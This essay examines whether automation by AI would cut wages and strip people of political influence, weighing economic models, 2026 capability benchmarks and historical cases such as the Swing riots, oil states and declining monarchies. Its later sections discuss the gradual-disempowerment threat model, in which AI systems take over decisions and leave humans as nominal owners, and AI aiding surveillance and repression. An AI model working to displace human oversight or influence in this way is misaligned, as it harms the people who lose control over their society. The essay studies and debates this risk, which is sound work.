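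Suppose a person can write 2 reports an hour and an AI system can write 4, but the AI system can also design medicines, which the person cannot do at all. The AI system gives up valuable medicines whenever it writes reports, while the person gives up very little. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in reports, and the two produce more in total if the person writes reports and the AI system designs medicines.

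This shows that the person can do something useful, but how much they can earn depends on what the AI system costs. If an hour of the AI system costs $0.50, it can supply reports at 12.5 cents each. No client would pay a person more than that for the same report, so a person who writes two an hour can earn at most $0.25 an hour. If computing power were so scarce that an hour of the AI system cost $100, each report would cost $25, and the person could charge up to $50 an hour. The person has a comparative advantage in both cases, but could live on the wage only in the second.

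So the wage depends on how scarce computing remains. There are reasons to expect some scarcity for a while. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers together managed about 10²¹ operations a second, less than a ten-thousandth of the total for all human brains, though an AI system may need fewer operations than a brain for the same task. Price already limits the use of the best models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, is too expensive for many tasks. But manufacturers can build more chips, and engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer of them. Either change lowers the cap on the person's wage.

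Restrepo explains why people and machines would not keep specialising in different essential tasks, as trading countries do in different goods. Computing power grows while the number of workers hardly does, so under specialisation the economy would have more and more of what machines made and a nearly fixed amount of what people made. To keep growing, it would have to put machines to work on the human tasks too. This is consistent with the textbook theory of trade, in which a country much larger than its trading partner often makes both goods and sets their relative price.

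### Work that might stay with people

The case for lasting human work therefore depends on something that machines cannot supply, or that buyers will not accept from them. One candidate is a task that limits output and resists automation. If a factory can automate everything except the final safety approval, its output depends on the few people who can give that approval, and they can demand high pay. This is why wages rise for so long in Korinek and Suh's model. But high pay also gives firms a strong reason to automate the last human tasks. Restrepo finds that when the pace of automation depends on progress in software, workers whose skills remain scarce can earn large premiums and then lose them abruptly when machines can do their last task.

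A society can also choose to reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. The economy loses little output at first, but in their simulation of a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth, it eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have had. A country under military or commercial pressure from its neighbours would find that hard to sustain. People might also lose patience with human judges if AI judges proved much fairer.

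People also value some things because a person made or did them. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine but weaker for a live concert or a friend's wedding speech, where the performer's identity is part of what the audience wants and no amount of computing can supply it.

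Wages for services that only people could provide might escape the cap. If owners of computers spent a constant 5% of their growing incomes on these services, and all of it went to the providers, those wages would grow as fast as the owners' incomes. Restrepo excludes this possibility by assuming that computing can replicate all work. Even if it were possible, the jobs would depend on the owners' tastes. Ricardo noticed two centuries ago that a landlord who spent his income on servants employed far more people than one who spent it on fine furniture, so labourers had an interest in how the rich spent their money.

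### What AI could do in late 2026

All these predictions about wages depend on AI that can do nearly everything. The best evidence that AI is getting close comes from AI research itself. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. A separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so that programming skill would not affect the result. On eight open-ended tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (range 1.15 to 4.37).

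A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert's run, so experts who offered only this part of the work would have to cut their price by more than 95% to compete. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although Sherburn finds no such acceleration in the final quality of the results.

But he gave the models their research problems, and choosing a problem is also part of research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Models also had trouble judging AI safety research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could pick the better of two proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable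 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

These results fit the calculator example surprisingly well. AI now does much more than arithmetic, but people still seem better at deciding which problems are worth working on. It is unclear how long this will last, and if people only chose the problems, there would be work for far fewer people.

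Ordinary office work is also still difficult for AI. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. The leading models averaged 65% in October. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Real work also requires finding the relevant background and using several tools.

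In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. An employer still needs somebody to find and correct the errors in work that meets about two-thirds of the requirements, so a model can do much of a job without removing the demand for people. That demand could fall quickly once the errors become rare enough to ignore.

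All of these tests involve work done at a computer. General AI, by definition, covers only cognitive tasks, so it could exist while people still laid bricks and nursed patients. Restrepo assumes that machines will be able to do physical work too, and Korinek and Suh thought in 2024 that advances in robotics would probably expose manual jobs in much the same way as office jobs. If robots lagged far behind, the outcome might resemble the burst of automation in the simulations. Displaced office workers would compete for manual jobs and push down wages, which would recover only as investment caught up. But people would still be necessary, and power-line repair crews could still stop a data centre by going on strike.

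## Whether people kept their influence because their work was needed

Earlier automation left most people with bargaining power, because employers and governments still needed them for whatever the machines couldn't do. A repair crew that can stop a data centre has the same kind of power. Kulveit and colleagues think this is largely why workers and voters kept their influence. If they are right, premise 2 of the objection may be true of the past, but it gives no reason to expect people to keep their influence if machines could replace them altogether.

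### Taxes, soldiers and the vote

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly traced the growth of European states to the demands of war. A ruler who wanted an army needed money, food and men from his subjects. He could take some of this by force, but people hid their grain, dodged recruiters and rebelled, so bargaining was often easier. In return for taxes and recruits, rulers conceded parliaments, legal rights and eventually votes.

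Kulveit and colleagues extend Tilly's account to modern states, which also need educated workers. They argue that this need led even autocracies to invest in schools and the rule of law, and that in South Korea and Taiwan these investments helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". AI could weaken each of these kinds of dependence on people, because a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and use AI to watch the population and operate weapons.

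Being needed has never guaranteed people political influence. Russian rulers depended on their peasants for grain and soldiers, and got both through serfdom. Swiss women worked on farms and in factories for generations before they gained the right to vote in federal elections in 1971. Being needed gives people leverage, but they have to be able to organise to use it. The argument for gradual disempowerment requires a further claim, that people who are no longer needed lose the influence they already have. This is harder to test, because no country has ever been able to do without the work of most of its people.

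The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a related argument in 2021. He pointed out that nearly all states in the past five thousand years were dictatorships, and that democracy has been common for only about two centuries. Other trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including witch burning in Europe.

Garfinkel drew on a theory by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson to explain the rise of democracy. Landowners had good reason to fear poor voters, who might divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also benefited from the schools that voters wanted. Unrest hurt them more than it hurt landowners, because it was easier to organise in cities and could disrupt long supply chains.

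Garfinkel thought full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines could break up protests. The rich would also have more to fear from elections, since a population living on welfare might vote to take much of their wealth. He would bet against democracy in such a world, though he cautioned that theories of why democracy spread are very hard to confirm. Von Knebel (2026) likewise argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracies arose from unusual conditions that may not last.

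### Threshing machines and the Reform Act

Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why frightened rulers would extend the vote when they could offer cheaper bread instead. Protesters know that a ruler can withdraw the bread once they have gone home, whereas the right to vote is harder to take back. In their theory, people's influence comes from their ability to cause disruption, which they can have even when nobody needs their work.

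The Swing riots are a good test because the rioters were losing work to machines. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to destroy the threshing machines that were replacing them. Over the following months, the unrest spread across southern and eastern England, where protesters burnt haystacks and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. Britain held one general election just before the riots peaked and another a few months after. The second was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

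Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots, counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies, and compared the counts with the election results. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the share of a constituency's seats won by reformers. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. By Aidt and Franck's most cautious estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%.

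Aidt and Franck checked whether riots were more common in places that were already turning towards reform. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots more than 50 kilometres away made no difference. Because the unrest had spread along the main roads from the village of Sevenoaks, they also used walking distance from Sevenoaks to isolate differences in rioting that were unrelated to local politics. This method gave much larger effects, big enough to account for all of the reformers' gain.

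In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) disputes these results. He attributes the larger estimates to the assumptions that the effect of riots was the same in every place and that each additional riot added the same amount to it. He concludes that the historical evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing reform or that fear of revolution moved the voters.

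Evidence from other countries supports the broader theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that the odds of suffrage reform in a European country were 75% higher when one of its neighbours had a revolution. For example, a 10% chance of reform would rise to about 16%.

The rioting farm labourers, whose work was losing its value, may have frightened voters into supporting the Reform Act of 1832, but the labourers gained little from it. The Act gave the vote mainly to townspeople with property worth at least £10 a year and to better-off tenants in the counties, so the electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The Whigs had sent troops against the rioters, with the quiet support of the Tories, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

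The riots were frightening partly because the state was weak. They overwhelmed the local militia, and the government had to send soldiers from elsewhere. A government that could identify whoever wrote the Captain Swing letters by their handwriting and monitor every road out of Kent might have felt no need to concede anything. The political scientist Boix expects AI to make states better at monitoring and repressing people, which would weaken the threat of disruption as well as strikes.

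### States that live from oil

Some governments already depend less than others on their citizens' work. An oil state can pay for its army and civil service with oil revenue, so it has less need to tax its citizens and less reason to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a preview of governments funded by AI profits.

In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research on natural resources and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. But comparisons between countries can mislead, because a country like Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. A dictator who ruins every other industry will also make his country look dependent on oil, even if oil did not put him in power.

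Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid these problems in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. If oil helps dictators stay in power, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as its oil income grows. They found no systematic tendency for this to happen.

Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies used to take much of the profit, and that governments in developing countries captured it only after the upheavals of the 1970s. If they are right, oil does little to make a ruler less dependent on his subjects until his government receives the money.

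This matters for proposals to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. A government that left AI profits with private firms would still need other revenue, but one that taxed those profits heavily would come to resemble the oil states of the 1980s.

Oil money need not have this effect, as Norway shows. Norway was a democracy long before it began to pump oil in 1971, and it still is one. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, lists Norway and Botswana as countries that have managed their resource wealth well. Norway's experience is compatible with the finding that oil helps existing dictatorships survive, and it suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and do most of the country's work, so we cannot learn from Norway how a democracy would fare if its citizens were no longer needed.

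Qatar may be closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Its citizens live well on gas and oil revenue but have little say in how they are governed, as people might in relative disempowerment. But migrants do most of the work, so even Qatar still depends on human labour.

### Whether people were ever in control

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Kulveit and colleagues by asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or chose the direction of modern culture. If people have never directed the forces that shape their lives, it is unclear what AI would take away from them.

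The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He agrees that no single body was ever in charge, but says that human preferences and decisions still did most to shape events, though some people's counted for more than others'. He argues that governments and companies needed people's cooperation, so those that treated people badly enough eventually broke down. This answer is persuasive on this point, because gradual disempowerment is about losing influence, and people can influence a process that nobody controls. It also slightly lowers the stakes of the argument, since people would be losing partial, uneven influence rather than control.

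Cowen also observed that a lone individual has almost no power against the rest of society, yet society rarely gangs up on anyone except criminals. He expected AI systems to be just as divided, with those in China and America unlikely to conspire with each other. Mowshowitz replied that the paper doesn't assume a conspiracy. Competing firms and governments would each have reason to hand decisions to AI. Rivalry among the AI systems would do nothing to protect people, just as rivalry among humans has done little to protect monkeys.

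Mowshowitz himself doubts that the link the paper draws between taxation and representation is crucial. He recalls that Mitt Romney, as a US presidential candidate in 2012, complained about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those Americans could still vote. He thinks ordinary people's influence comes from their ability to strike, rebel or simply stop working.

Pensioners are even harder to reconcile with the claim that influence depends on work, because they keep their influence after they stop working. They may owe some of it to workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners also show that voting rights can protect people who have no work to withhold, at least while such people are a minority in a society that depends on human labour.

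### Owning the machines

If wages lose their importance, people might keep their influence by owning the machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that when human work has no value, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition would probably push those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left.

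Davidson accepts that most people own little and could lose nearly all their influence. He therefore expects a small group of people to end up with power, which he thinks is about ten times more likely than a future in which AI follows its owners' wishes and yet everyone is disempowered. He doubts that presidents and chief executives with honest AI advisers would fail to notice they were losing control. For a majority without capital, it might make little difference whether a few people were still in charge.

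The history of the aristocracy poses a difficulty for Davidson's argument. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats dominated Parliament and owned most of the land, which was then the main economic asset. Factories, canals and railways needed a great deal of capital, which should have favoured people who already had it. Yet *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that aristocrats failed to keep their relative power, in many countries without any violence. The essay adds that countries where aristocrats kept control tended to industrialise less and fall behind.

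The researcher Matthew Barnett draws a more optimistic lesson from the same history. Aristocrats lost power relative to everyone else, but they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people eventually lived much better. He thinks humans could likewise prosper alongside more powerful AI by trading with it and relying on the law. He compares this to how retired people live on their savings without fearing that stronger people will rob them. But Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms.

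Barnett's comparison has a weakness even if he is right about aristocrats' incomes. Aristocrats lost their privileges to other people, and they kept the ordinary rights of citizens in a state that had to satisfy people much like them. They could also take a job or marry into a banking family. Humans who lost influence to AI would have no such position to fall back on. Barnett doesn't regard the loss of relative power as a disaster in itself, because he thinks AI systems may come to deserve moral consideration. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore partly about what is good, which the history of the aristocracy can't settle.

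In comments on Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that shares and land have value only while a state enforces the owner's rights. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so nothing would change. Duvenaud replied that wages now limit the harm from losing property. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. Once everyone was without wages, like the pensioner, people would depend on the state to protect their property at a time when the state no longer needed them.

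Duvenaud also noted that at the time most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in the leading AI companies. Another commenter pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much, so they don't explain why AI would pull ahead of human investors. The rules would more likely favour the people who are allowed to invest, as Davidson expects.

Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI once, give everyone a stake in the market and forbid them to spend more than the returns. Citizens would have an income without depending on a yearly decision to support them, but a later government could still seize the shares or change the rules. Duvenaud conceded to Wiblin that he has no decisive argument that people would lose such an income. Continuing to pay them might cost a vast machine economy very little.

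### How kings lost their power

Kulveit also disputed Davidson's assumption that people with formal power will keep exercising it. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs in the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent. Owners of AI companies could likewise become the nominal heads of organisations that AI systems run.

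A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. James II tried to rule against Parliament and lost his throne to a king who accepted tighter limits. Louis XVI was guillotined in France, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to the others. On this reading, a fair comparison would be AI violently taking over a few countries and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to the sudden takeover that the paper sets aside.

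The commenter is right about how the largest transfers of power began. But Queen Victoria was weaker than William III even though no one had overthrown her. Much of the monarchy's decline after 1689 came through custom, as ministers with a majority in Parliament took over decisions that monarchs had once made. The commenter also allowed that persuasion helped, because the best writers were usually commoners, and kings and nobles read them. The British case therefore supports a mixed explanation, in which violence set limits on royal power and gradual change removed much of the power that remained.

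In both phases, the king gave way to people whose money and cooperation he needed. Parliament could refuse him taxes, and soldiers could change sides, as many of James II's did. This fits Tilly's account well, but it is less useful as a model of AI displacing people, because people would lose influence to AI systems that were needed in their place.

### Resistance

Another criticism is that people would resist disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as protests, strikes and political movements. He thinks they treat the public as onlookers and too readily assume that AI-assisted police would contain a revolt. He expects conflict between groups that make their living from the AI industry and groups that lose out because of it,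 with different results in Europe, China and the United States.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a social upheaval set off by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists. If enough people believed the warnings about disempowerment, they might change the course of AI and prove the warnings wrong. This is a reasonable criticism of any forecast in which society moves smoothly towards disaster.

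History gives more support to the prediction that people will resist than to the hope that they will succeed. Jedlička cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters, but admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. In both cases the machines stayed in use or came back. He uses historical comparisons to help readers think about AI and doesn't claim that AI will repeat them. He also accepts that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment could proceed much as described for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

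Hollywood screenwriters did better in 2023, when they struck and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. But the writers won because the studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. Resistance would therefore have the best chance while AI still depended on many human workers, so people would have to see the danger before most of them had lost their jobs.

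If people waited until their work was no longer needed, they would have more time to protest but less bargaining power. Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments can tolerate civil disobedience today partly because most people have to go to work. He expects that if 30% or 40% of the population were free to block roads all day, even democratic governments would restrict the right to protest, and that they would no longer need to let people move about freely to keep the economy running.
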